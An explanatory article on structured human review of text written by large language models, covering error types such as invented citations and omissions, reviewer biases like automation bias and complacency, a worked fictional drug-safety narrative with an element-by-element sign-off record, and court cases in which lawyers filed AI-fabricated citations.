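# Structured human review of text written by large language models: checking against sources, signing off each element and rotating reviewers

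## Why reviewers miss errors in machine-written text

Structured human review is a set of procedures for checking text written by a large language model before anyone relies on it. Lawyers use such models to draft court filings, clinicians to write up consultations, and companies to prepare documents for regulators. In ordinary review, one person reads the draft from beginning to end, corrects what looks wrong and approves the whole. A structured review divides the text into *elements*, the smallest parts that can be right or wrong by themselves, such as a dose, a date, a quotation or a citation. In *source-grounded checking*, the reviewer compares each element with the original document that should support it. In *element-level sign-off*, the reviewer records a separate decision for each element, along with their name and the source passage. *Reviewer rotation* changes the reviewer within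 a session, between stages of one document or over months.

Reviews are structured because qualified people approve errors in machine-written text. This happens partly because of the text itself and partly because of how people behave when they supervise a machine that is usually right.

### How a model comes to write a fluent falsehood

A large language model produces text one word or word-fragment at a time, choosing each from a set of likely continuations. It learns the probabilities from a very large body of existing writing. Developers can attach a search tool or a database, but the generating step contains no check against the facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors would occur even if the training text contained none. The argument compares writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and false ones, which can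 be done using the model's own probabilities. The rate of false output is at least about twice the rate of sorting mistakes, less some correction terms that are small in the cases of interest. Birthdays are the standard example, because no pattern links a person to a date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

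Later training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most give a point for a correct answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so a model that guesses scores higher. When they asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title and added a year, and all the titles and years were wrong.

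An answer like that has none of the signs by which readers recognise careless work. Its grammar is sound and its date is exact. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes model output as often indistinguishable from expert writing.

False legal citations became rarer in successive versions of ChatGPT, then more common again. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight versions and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations they produced. About 25% were false in the early versions, 1.23% in the best version of mid-2024, and 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The researchers counted only citations to cases that do not exist or that carry another case's name, so the true rates are higher. They did not test models released since, which may do better or worse.

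### Five kinds of error

The simplest kind of error is the *invented source*. In a 2025 Nevada case, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited a decision called "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist.

A *real source that does not support the claim* is harder to catch. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, imagine someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. An answer of "yes" could cite Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), a real rule that does give 30 days for appeals. But the next provision, 4(a)(1)(B), gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Magesh and colleagues, who tested commercial legal research tools in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), call such answers misgrounded and count them as hallucinations.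 By their analysis, the linked citations that the publisher LexisNexis advertised as "hallucination-free" were so only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

An *altered detail* is a statement based on the source but with one component changed. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examined machine summaries of reports on thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from an artery in the brain. About 45% of the false statements gave the wrong side (left or right) for the vessel. In legal text, the equivalent is a quotation with one or two words replaced.

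An *unsupported addition* has no basis in the source. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that, during development at hospitals in Taiwan, a model sometimes wrote an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers tightened the instructions and required a nurse to confirm every note. They still judged the remaining risk unacceptable and stopped using the model for vital signs.

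The last kind is the *omission*, a fact that the source establishes and the output should contain but leaves out. For example, a consultation note might leave out a drug allergy that the patient mentioned. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, on hospital discharge instructions, limits the term to information that safe care requires. This restriction is useful because every summary leaves something out.

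In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors compare 450 machine-written notes with the transcripts of the consultations, two doctors to each note. The doctors looked for the basis of each note sentence in the transcript, then checked each transcript sentence to decide whether the note should have contained it. Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) had no proper basis, and the doctors rated 84 of these as able to change diagnosis or treatment. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) were wrongly left out of the notes, 286 of them with the same potential for harm. An omission was less likely to be serious than a false sentence, but there were more than three times as many serious omissions as serious false sentences. The authors work at Tortus AI, which develops such software. The figures pool 18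 experimental set-ups, some much worse than others.

Few of these errors are visible in the text alone. A reader may notice a note that names the left artery in one line and the right in another, a temperature no living patient could have, an empty "allergies" heading, or a citation to a series of law reports that does not exist. But a plausible invented case looks the same as a real one until someone searches for it. A misgrounded claim is harder to catch because the cited source exists, and the reviewer has to read it closely enough to see that it does not support the claim. To find altered details and additions, the reviewer has to compare the text with the source. A reviewer who only checks what the text says against the source can still miss omissions, because nothing in the text points to the missing fact.

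### Detection rate and false alarms

Testing whether a review procedure helps requires scoring reviewers, and the obvious score, the share of elements judged correctly, is misleading. Suppose a document has 100 elements, five of them wrong. One reviewer approves everything without reading and scores 95%. Another checks the text against the source, catches four of the five errors, but flags six correct elements as wrong, and scores 93%.

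| | Approves everything | Checks against the source |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Correct elements marked wrong, of 95 | 0 | 6 |
| Judgements correct, of 100 | 95 | 93 |
| Detection rate | 0% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 6.3% |

If 5 of 100 elements contain errors, a reviewer who approves all 100 is right 95% of the time but catches nothing. A more useful reviewer, who catches errors but also marks some correct elements as wrong, can score lower. The *detection rate* is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct elements that the reviewer marks as wrong. Neither rate means much without the other, since a reviewer who rejected all 100 elements would have a detection rate of 100%.

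### Four mechanisms

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output in spite of available evidence against it. The concept comes from research on aviation and healthcare. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, whose definition *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, from omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning of it. A lawyer who files an invented case commits the former. A doctor who forgets the allergy because the draft note does not mention it commits the latter. (An omission in the text is a gap in the document; Mosier's omission error is the human failure to notice.)

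A reviewer shows *complacency* when they check less closely because the machine has usually been right. In the classic experiment, by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993, participants did some tasks by hand in a simplified flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Those whose system was steadily reliable missed far more of its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. The effect seems to depend on the reviewer having other work to do. In their review of the field, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They also proposed a single model for complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately. The distinction is still useful for designing a review,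 because a complacent reviewer never opens the source, while a biased one may have it open and still side with the draft.

*Anchoring* also occurs without machine-written text. In a study reported in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. The number influenced people's estimates even though they could see that it was produced by chance. A model's draft is a far more credible starting point than a random number, and the reviewer usually sees it before forming any view of what the document should contain. Experiments that vary the order of judgement can measure how much this impairs the review.

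The fourth mechanism, the *vigilance decrement*, is the fall in detection as a monotonous watching task goes on. Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s at the request of the Royal Air Force. His observers watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy dropped by about 10% within the first half hour and declined more slowly after that. It is uncertain how far this result applies to documents, because Mackworth's observers could not look again at a signal they had missed, whereas a page stays in view until the reader moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same contrast between vigilance tasks and X-ray images. Trials on fatigue in other inspection work are more similar to document review.

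People often confuse vigilance decrement, which comes from fatigue, with complacency, which comes from trust. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may grow less watchful when a model rarely errs. It calls this a vigilance decrement, but it is describing complacency. The distinction matters because a break may restore a tired reviewer's attention but will not make reviewers more suspicious of a model they trust.

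### When errors are rare

Errors are harder to find when they are rare. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training does not protect against this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites the same effect in radiologists and airport screeners, and describes it as stubborn.

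Psychologists analyse such results with two quantities calculated from the detection rate, *H*, and the false-alarm rate, *F*. The function *z* converts each rate into standard deviations on the normal curve. Sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), measures how well a person can tell errors from correct items. The criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], measures how much evidence the person wants before calling something an error. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (a large shift in the criterion), while their sensitivity did not change reliably.

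The second reviewer in the table has a sensitivity of about 2.4 and a criterion of about 0.34. If the criterion rises to 1 and sensitivity stays the same, the detection rate falls from 80% to 57% and the false-alarm rate falls from 6.3% to 1.4%. The share of correct judgements rises from 93% to about 96.5%, so a supervisor who tracked only that share would see an improvement.

The effect of rarity on image searches may not carry over fully to text. Caruso and colleagues found that small studies reported the largest shifts, which may reflect selective publication. They also found a larger shift when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, which document reviewers seldom do. In some tasks where people sorted items into categories without feedback, the effect was reversed, and they counted more borderline items as targets when targets became rare. Deciding whether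 a citation supports a sentence seems at least as similar to sorting as to searching. The cause of the misses is also disputed. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of them to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. Still, Asgari and colleagues found faults in 1.47% of sentences, which is well within the range where people searching images perform poorly.

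### What each procedure counters

Checking a draft against its sources counters automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence, because it requires the reviewer to look for that evidence. It counters anchoring only if the reviewer reads the source before the draft. A reviewer who reads the draft first and then looks for a matching passage is still anchored to the draft.

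Signing off each element separately counters complacency because the reviewer has to do something at each one. A reviewer who approves a document as a whole can skim half of it without leaving any trace. However, ticking a long list of near-identical items can itself become monotonous. Reviewers also miss omissions unless someone draws up the list of elements from the source, because a fact missing from the text would otherwise have no entry to sign.

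Rotating reviewers within a session addresses the vigilance decrement, the tendency to detect fewer errors the longer a task goes on. Rotating them over months may also reduce complacency, because a newcomer has not had a long run of good experience with the model. An *independent second reading*, by someone who does not know what the first reviewer found, prevents the first reviewer's verdict from anchoring the second's, although both start from the same draft.

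None of the three procedures changes how rare errors are. In image search, Wolfe and colleagues inserted short blocks with frequent targets and immediate feedback, which made observers more willing to report rare targets in the blocks that followed. The nearest equivalent in document review is the *planted error*, which someone adds to a text deliberately, usually to measure whether reviewers catch it.

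## How a structured review is carried out

The steps are easiest to follow on a single document. A company reporting a drug trial to a regulator has to include *patient safety narratives*, short accounts of what happened to participants who died or had a serious adverse event. Language models can draft these narratives. Cossio and Pazos tested Google's Gemini model on the task in *Leveraging Generative AI for Efficient Patient Safety Narrative Drafting*. The example below is fictional, including the patient, the drug and the source documents.

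> Patient 1047 started the study drug for rheumatoid arthritis on 3 March, at 20 mg once daily. On 24 March she went into hospital with acute kidney injury caused by dehydration. Her serum creatinine was 212 µmol/L. Doctors stopped the study drug that day, and her kidney function had recovered by 2 April. The investigator judged the event possibly related to the study drug.

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. The investigator is the doctor who runs the trial at that hospital. A table above the narrative gives the patient's age and sex. A reader who has only the draft cannot tell that it gives the wrong dose, includes a cause that no document supports and leaves out an important fact.

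### Opening the originals

The reviewer first collects the documents the narrative should be based on. According to *Quality Control Review of Safety Narratives*, a 2019 American Medical Writers Association (AMWA) article based on a talk by Kent Steinriede, these usually include the *listings* (tables of all the data gathered on each patient), the form on which the investigator reported the event, letters from the investigator, and the study protocol.

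If the drafting tool also summarises the case, the reviewer should not read that summary. A summary by the same model may repeat the 20 mg, and the reviewer would then see two texts agree and approve the dose. The reviewer also needs to know that an original is genuine. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins describes *Arbuckle v Tanner*, a court case in which machine-made transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, though she had neither transcribed nor certified them. Rereading the suspect transcripts would not have been enough to reveal this. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber.

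Sources sometimes disagree, so a team should decide in advance which one to use for each fact. Otherwise a reviewer can pick whichever source matches the draft. Steinriede's rule was to treat the listings as primary for the patient's identity, coded medical terms, the dates on which medication started and stopped, and whether the event was related to the drug. He also advised asking whether the trial's database was locked. If staff can still change the data, the narrative may need checking again.

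### Listing the facts before reading the draft

Comparing the draft's statements with their sources will not reveal omissions. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, explain that omissions are harder to detect because there is "no fixed set of claims to verify". A reviewer has to read the source, decide which facts matter, and then check whether the draft covers them. Omissions are common. In one evaluation the paper cites, clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 unsupported statements in 147 machine-written chart summaries.

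The review needs two passes. In the first, the reviewer checks each claim in the draft against the source. In the second, the reviewer checks the draft for omissions, using a list of facts that the source establishes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that making such a list first also helps software detect omissions. It is best to write the list before opening the draft, so that the draft doesn't influence what goes on it.

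For safety narratives, the international guideline ICH E3 already provides much of the list's structure. It requires each narrative to cover, among other things, the patient's medical history, the study drug and its dose, other relevant medication, the event and its intensity, laboratory results, and the opinions of the investigator and the company on the cause. The reviewer takes these headings one at a time and writes down what the originals contain. Under other medication, the listing for patient 1047 shows ibuprofen, 400 mg three times daily, from 17 to 24 March. The reviewer adds it to the list because ibuprofen can damage the kidneys, but might leave out a vitamin supplement that she had taken for years.

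Documents without such a guideline leave more to the reviewer, but software can suggest possible omissions. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would reflect in the summary. Their system took the 100 highest-ranked sentences and reported those that a machine-written summary did not cover. Two clinicians examined its top ten suggestions for each of 25 admissions. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 of the ten as real omissions, compared with 3.32 when a general language model did the ranking. Each suggestion came with a short machine-written explanation, which may have made the clinicians more likely to agree. A system trained on past summaries will also tend to miss whatever clinicians habitually left out. Its suggestions can add to the reviewer's own list but are a poor substitute for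 it.

### Splitting the draft into elements

Now the reviewer opens the draft and divides it into elements. The phrase "Started the study drug for rheumatoid arthritis on 3 March, at 20 mg once daily" contains three: the disease, the date and the dose. The whole narrative contains ten.

Reviewers can split a text into sentences or into single claims. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) did both with summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Splitting by claim produced 9,108 items, about 2.2 times as many as splitting by sentence. Three clinicians then compared each item with the patient's record. For machine-written summaries, they agreed on 88.5% of single claims and 84.7% of sentences. Part of the gap may come from sentences that are half true and half false, which force a reviewer to choose.

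But splitting a sentence can also remove the error in it. "Acute kidney injury caused by dehydration" might become "she had acute kidney injury" and "she was dehydrated". The documents support both statements, but the false claim that one caused the other is no longer there to check. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, concludes that splitting improves accuracy but adds noise, and finds no established criterion for when it preserves the truth of the original. The safest practice is to make every link between facts a separate element, including causes, comparisons and words such as "despite" or "after". The split should also preserve qualifications. If "possibly related" becomes "related", the reviewer will be checking a claim that the draft does not make.

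### Comparing each element with its source

For each element, the reviewer finds the matching passage in the source, compares the two and records the result before moving on. Steinriede recommended using two screens, one for the narrative and one for the sources, and highlighting what has already been checked.

When checking a dose, the reviewer needs to find the right passage, not just a matching one. Suppose the draft says patient 1047 received 20 mg, and the protocol describes two groups of patients, one on 10 mg and one on 20 mg. A search for "20 mg" would succeed, and the dose is plausible. Only the dosing listing for patient 1047 shows that she was in the 10 mg group. The reviewer should therefore look up the patient and then her dose, instead of searching the sources for the draft's figure.

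The cause needs a different kind of care because the narrative presents an inference as an established fact. The investigator's form mentions that the patient was dehydrated on admission and that she had acute kidney injury, but neither the form nor any other document connects the two. A reviewer with medical training might well find the connection likely, since dehydration does cause kidney injury, but that would be the reviewer's own inference. Chung and colleagues give a similar example from a machine-written summary, which attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock although, according to the notes, doctors had intubated him for a procedure.

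The last element reports an opinion, so the reviewer checks whether the investigator actually wrote "possibly related". The company considers separately, in its own medical assessment, whether the investigator was right.

Chung and colleagues allowed three verdicts: supported, not supported and not addressed. Their clinicians disagreed mostly about the second and third. Where at least one of them had marked a single claim in a machine-written summary as not supported, agreement was only 34%. Part of the drop comes from the selection, which leaves out every claim that all three considered supported. Still, clinicians were seldom unanimous that a claim lacked support, so a team needs clear definitions. A workable set has four verdicts:

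- *Supported*: the source passage establishes the element as worded, including any qualification.
- *Contradicted*: the source gives a different fact.
- *Not found*: the reviewer has searched the agreed documents and none of them establishes the element.
- *Needs judgement*: the relevant passage is there, but deciding whether it supports the element takes expertise or authority that the reviewer does not have.

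A physician has to judge the claim that the patient's kidney function had recovered. Her creatinine was 74 µmol/L before treatment. On 2 April it was 98, much lower than on admission but still above the level before treatment.

After finishing the ten elements, the reviewer returns to the list made from the originals, looks for each fact in the draft and finds that the ibuprofen is missing. This pass also involves judgement, because a text can cover a fact partly or indirectly. Lin and colleagues asked two clinicians to label 300 sentences by whether a summary left them out, reflected them indirectly or stated them. The two agreed well but far from perfectly, with a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A third person settled the differences.

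### The sign-off record

The reviewer's decisions on patient 1047 would look like this:

| | Element | Source location and content | Verdict | Reviewer | Time, 12 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Had rheumatoid arthritis | Patient profile, page 1 | Supported | A. Moreau | 10:02 |
| 2 | Started the study drug on 3 March | Dosing listing, row 1 | Supported | A. Moreau | 10:04 |
| 3 | Took 20 mg once daily | Dosing listing, row 1: 10 mg once daily | Contradicted | A. Moreau | 10:05 |
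| 4 | Went into hospital on 24 March | Event form, description | Supported | A. Moreau | 10:08 |
| 5 | Had acute kidney injury | Adverse event listing, row 4 | Supported | A. Moreau | 10:09 |
| 6 | Dehydration caused the injury | Event form mentions both, without a link; nothing in letters or listings | Not found | A. Moreau | 10:16 |
| 7 | Creatinine was 212 µmol/L | Laboratory listing, 24 March | Supported | A. Moreau | 10:17 |
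| 8 | Doctors stopped the study drug on 24 March | Dosing listing, row 1 | Supported | A. Moreau | 10:18 |
| 9 | Kidney function had recovered by 2 April | Laboratory listing: 74 on 3 March, 98 on 2 April | Needs judgement | A. Moreau | 10:21 |
| 10 | Investigator judged the event possibly related | Adverse event listing, row 4 | Supported | A. Moreau | 10:22 |
| 11 | No mention of ibuprofen, 17 to 24 March | Medication listing, row 3 | Omitted | A. Moreau | 10:27 |

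The source column is the most important part of the record. A reviewer can write "supported" without opening the source, but it is harder to give the row of a listing without having looked at it, and a colleague can check the entry in seconds. A "not found" verdict has no passage to cite, so the record should name the documents searched.

US drug regulation prescribes parts of such a record. eCFR's *Signature manifestations* requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. Stating the meaning is useful here because "A. Moreau compared this dose with the listing" is a narrower statement than "A. Moreau approves this document". The Code of Federal Regulations (2003) also requires a time-stamped audit trail in which later changes do not hide earlier entries. If Moreau changes a verdict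 from "not found" to "supported", the record should show both verdicts and the new source.

Any omission, or any element marked "contradicted" or "not found", blocks release. An element marked "needs judgement" also blocks release until a named person with the right expertise decides. In the example, an editor changes the dose to 10 mg and adds the ibuprofen with its dates. The causal claim must be removed unless the investigator confirms it in a letter, which then becomes its source. The physician decides against "recovered" and asks for the two creatinine values instead.

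Teams may want a lighter rule for trivial errors, and *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) offers a usable test for identifying them. In that study, an oncologist with the patient record open judged whether each error could influence diagnostic reasoning, treatment decisions or patient management. A misspelt hospital name could not, so an editor could correct it without delaying the document. The person who made the error, or anyone in a hurry to file the document, should not classify it.

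Every correction produces a new version, which a signature on the old one does not cover. If an editor changes only a dose, only the dose needs another check. If the model rewrites the paragraph, every element in it must be checked and signed again, because the model may have changed something that was correct. Hopkins recommends tying approval to a specific version, and cites a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had removed invented authorities from a draft and prepared a corrected one. The uncorrected draft was filed instead. A simple safeguard is to record the file's version number or digital fingerprint next to the signatures and compare it with the file that is sent out.

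### Choosing what to check first

Checking everything may take too long. The trial report in the example might need several hundred narratives, and *Narratives for a clinical study report* describes how manual preparation led to a full check of the data in each one. Chung and colleagues' clinicians spent 1,618 hours on 13,290 items, with three people judging each item, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that rate, one person would need about 120 hours to check 300 narratives of ten elements each, before any search for omissions. Looking up a row in a listing is quicker than searching the notes of a whole hospital stay, so the real figure may be lower, but it is still high enough to tempt a busy team to skim.

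The alternative is to rank the elements by how much harm an error would do and how often the model gets that kind of element wrong. In the example, the dose, the cause, the outcome and the investigator's opinion come first, because an error in any of them could lead a regulator to the wrong conclusion about the drug. The search for missing medication belongs in the same group. Dates and laboratory values come next, and the patient's underlying disease, which is the same for everyone in the trial, comes last.

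The team should rank elements by type before anyone reads the draft. Reviewers who choose what to check as they go will choose what looks odd and miss plausible errors, such as a wrong dose of 20 mg. A random sample of the lower-ranked elements is better than the first few on each page. One error in the sample is a reason to check the rest of that type. Reviewers should leave the record blank for elements nobody has checked, so that no one later assumes they are supported.

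### True parts and a misleading whole

Suppose the editor has made all the corrections, and the narrative now reads as follows:

> Patient 1047, who had taken ibuprofen, started the study drug for rheumatoid arthritis on 3 March, at 10 mg once daily. On 24 March she went into hospital with acute kidney injury. Doctors stopped the study drug that day, and her creatinine had fallen from 212 to 98 µmol/L by 2 April.

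Every element is true, but most readers would conclude that the ibuprofen came before the study drug and that stopping the study drug helped the kidneys recover. In fact, the patient started ibuprofen two weeks after the study drug and stopped both on the same day. The documents cannot show which drug was responsible, if either was. Moreau could sign every element and the narrative would still mislead. The second pass could catch the editor's omission of the ibuprofen dates, but the order of the sentences is not an element.

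Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test around this problem. They took 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes, had a model split each into events, and shuffled them. The model then wrote a fluent story in the new order. Each event was still true, but the story implied different causes. One story made a man's violence look like a response to his partner going out with someone else, although the violence had come first.

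The researchers then tested how well several programs could tell the accurate summaries from the reordered ones, on a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation. FactScore, a method that splits a text into single facts and checks each one, scored 50.5. The same language model scored 64.2 when it read the whole text, so splitting removed most of its limited ability to tell the summaries apart. These were small or older models, and the study did not test human reviewers in this way, but a human reviewer working through a list of facts would also not check the order of events unless it was on the list. The researchers' own method, which checks the order separately, did over 8% better than the other methods that split the text.

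Missing qualifications have a similar effect. *The Deliberative Illusion*, a study of discussions between language models, found that even when many facts survive, losing caveats or counterevidence can make them misleading. The problem also arises in ordinary work on safety narratives. DIA Global Forum (2026) surveyed ten people who do this work, too few to generalise from, and most said that quality control focuses on technical details. The article compares two accounts of one patient with nausea. Both contain the same core information, but one sets out the events in order and explains why the drug was suspected, while the other leaves readers to work out the timeline.

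After checking the elements, the reviewer needs to read the whole narrative. The reviewer draws up a timeline from the originals, places the narrative next to it and writes down what a reader would conclude about the cause. If that conclusion goes further than the sources do, the text has to change. Steinriede advised reading all the narratives in a batch first, to find out what happened to each patient. That makes sense for finding inconsistencies between narratives. But when a model has written the batch, a reviewer who starts there sees the model's version of events before the patient's data, so the list of facts from the originals should still come first.

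### Three ways to change the reviewer

Reviewers can exchange tasks within a session to counter the vigilance decrement. According to AMWA, narratives usually arrive for review in batches of five or ten. After one batch, Moreau might switch from comparing doses and dates to listing facts for the next batch, while a colleague takes over the comparisons. Steinriede advised taking a break after losing attention or making a mistake. But reviewers who have just overlooked an error rarely know it, so switching tasks at fixed intervals is more dependable than waiting for them to notice.

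Before the narrative goes into the study report, a fresh reader checks the current draft against the originals. To prevent anchoring, this reader does not see Moreau's record. Someone who saw ten signatures would naturally look only at the elements Moreau had questioned, and anything she had wrongly approved would pass again. To save time, the second reading can cover only the highest-ranked elements and the list of omissions.

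Handing a document from one person to another also creates errors. Nearly all respondents to the DIA Global Forum survey named handovers as a reason narratives diverge, and according to the article, medical reviewers may change the wording about causes late in the process. Someone trying to shorten the text could change "possibly related" to "related". One way to limit this is to have second readers return only verdicts and comments, while a single editor makes all the changes and sends the altered elements back for checking.

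Rotating reviewers over months is meant to prevent complacency, which Moreau could develop after several hundred narratives with hardly an error. It may not work if colleagues describe the model as reliable to the new reviewer, who may then trust it from the first day. The new reviewer also does not know which listing is primary or how this model tends to go wrong. Hopkins regards such experience as part of the safeguard and warns that losing it weakens a review even when the written procedure stays the same. Having the old and new reviewers separately check the same narratives for a time would pass on some of that knowledge, and differences between their records would show where either had become careless.

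### Judging before the machine does

In all the procedures so far, a person reviews what a machine has written. Alternatively, the reviewer can decide first, using the originals to answer a set of questions. The model answers the same questions separately, and someone then compares the two sets of answers and settles the differences. The University of Glasgow's risk-of-bias project uses this sequence. Risk of bias is the possibility that flaws in a study's design or conduct have distorted its results, and researchers assess it for each study when they combine the findings of many.

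For patient 1047, the questions might include the dose, the date the drug was stopped, other medication in the month before the event, and any cause the investigator gave. Moreau writes "10 mg", "24 March", "ibuprofen" and "none given". The model's answers are "20 mg", "24 March", "none" and "dehydration". An adjudicator resolves each of the three differences by checking the original documents. It helps if the adjudicator does not know which answers came from the model, since knowing could bias the decision either way.

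Moreau answers before seeing any of the model's answers, so she cannot be anchored to them or simply approve them. The adjudicator then focuses on the places where their answers differ, since at least one of the two must be wrong or the question is unclear. Errors are far more common there than on a random page of the draft.

The arrangement works best for questions with short answers. Two narratives written independently will differ in almost every sentence, and most of the differences will not matter, so a team has to turn the narrative into a form before it can compare anything. The arrangement also saves little labour, because the person does the whole task and the model only adds a second opinion. The comparison shows only disagreements, so if Moreau and the model both take the dose from the wrong group in the protocol, nobody looks again. A team that relies on this sequence should therefore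 also send the adjudicator a random sample of the matching answers.

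## Case reports of reviews that failed

Most detailed accounts of failed reviews come from courts. When a lawyer files invented material, a judge can demand to know who read the draft and what they checked, and can then publish the answer. Hospitals and companies seldom have to explain themselves in public, so outsiders learn less about how their reviews fail.

### Supervisors who did not open the cases

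The fullest account is *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), a disciplinary order from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. At Sethi Law Group, a California immigration firm, a licensed lawyer prepared the statement of facts for briefs, and law graduates who were not yet licensed found the authorities and wrote the legal arguments. The firm said it banned generative AI and told the writers to check their own citations. Mike Sethi, who signed the briefs, and William Rounds, who argued the case, admitted that they "do not normally vet citations" in their own review, so any checking was left to the person who had added the citation.

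The opening brief, in an asylum case, cited two decisions that do not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". It also attributed sentences to two real decisions that do not contain them. The government's lawyers did not mention the errors in their answer. Rounds noticed the two invented cases while preparing for the hearing, and Sethi asked the court to replace them, calling them typographical errors. The judges then checked the firm's reply brief and found that it misused real decisions. For example, it cited *Singh v. Gonzales* on translation errors and an applicant's credibility, but that decision concerns a late request to reopen a case. They also found invented cases in two of Sethi's other briefs, including "Eduardo v. Garland" with the same false reference.

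The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. It said the penalty was severe because of their repeated denials, and did not object to the use of AI itself. The firm has since hired a licensed lawyer to read everything the graduates write. This may not prevent similar errors unless the new lawyer also reads the cited cases, because Sethi had reviewed the briefs too, but without opening the cases. The court also ordered the firm's lawyers to declare in every filing for two years whether they used AI, and to certify that all citations and quotations refer to existing authority. *Singh v. Gonzales* exists, so a lawyer who checked only that the cases existed would have missed that error.

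Checking only that the cited decisions existed would have caught even less in a Texas case. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) listed 16 invented quotations and five other misstatements in one reply brief, most of them attached to real decisions. The brief described one of these decisions as reversing a penalty that it had upheld. It also quoted words that the opposing side had never written and wrongly denied that the opposing side had served a motion.

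Heather Hersh was the only lawyer who signed the brief. The court found errors in it and asked her how she had verified it. She described no steps, so the judges concluded that she had taken none. She blamed summaries in public legal databases, but the judges searched and found none that contained the quotations. They fined her $2,500. The order records no new review procedure. It does mention that in June 2025, after a judge had found her conduct in another case reckless, Hersh swore that her firm had taken measures to reinforce professional standards, including discussions about diligence and candour. Such discussions may be worthwhile, but they do not add a step to the review of a document. She filed the faulty brief about three months later.

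A good record can also persuade a supervisor to check less. In the District of Arizona's *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security*, a lawyer said that an experienced outside writer had drafted her brief and that "we relied on her professionalism and prior performance". This resembles complacency towards a machine, although the lawyer was trusting a person who may have been using one. The lawyer's firm now requires writers to hand in research logs and reviewing lawyers to check each citation. The judge sanctioned the lawyer anyway, in a 24-page opinion with a table of the brief's failings, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Another Week, Another AI Hallucination Sanction*.

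Judges have usually punished the lawyer who filed the document. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes a rarer case, in which a California lawyer was fined $1,001, mainly for failing to supervise a colleague.

### Drafts that skipped the review

Two US federal judges withdrew decisions in 2025 although both had a review procedure. Each wrote to the courts' administrative office that an early draft had been published without going through that procedure.

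A law student interning for Judge Neals (2025) in New Jersey used ChatGPT to research an investor lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The judge's staff normally review a draft opinion at several levels and run citation-checking software on it, but this draft went onto the court record by mistake on 30 June. Defence lawyers wrote to him on 22 July that the opinion misstated the outcomes and holdings of earlier cases, as ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports. Neals had already told his staff not to use generative AI for legal research, but only orally. He has now put the ban in writing and says he has strengthened the review, without giving details.

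In Mississippi, a clerk to Judge Wingate (2025) used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order, which forbids a party to act until the court can fully hear the matter. The court issued the early draft on 20 July and replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. His staff also attach printed copies of all the cited cases to the final draft.

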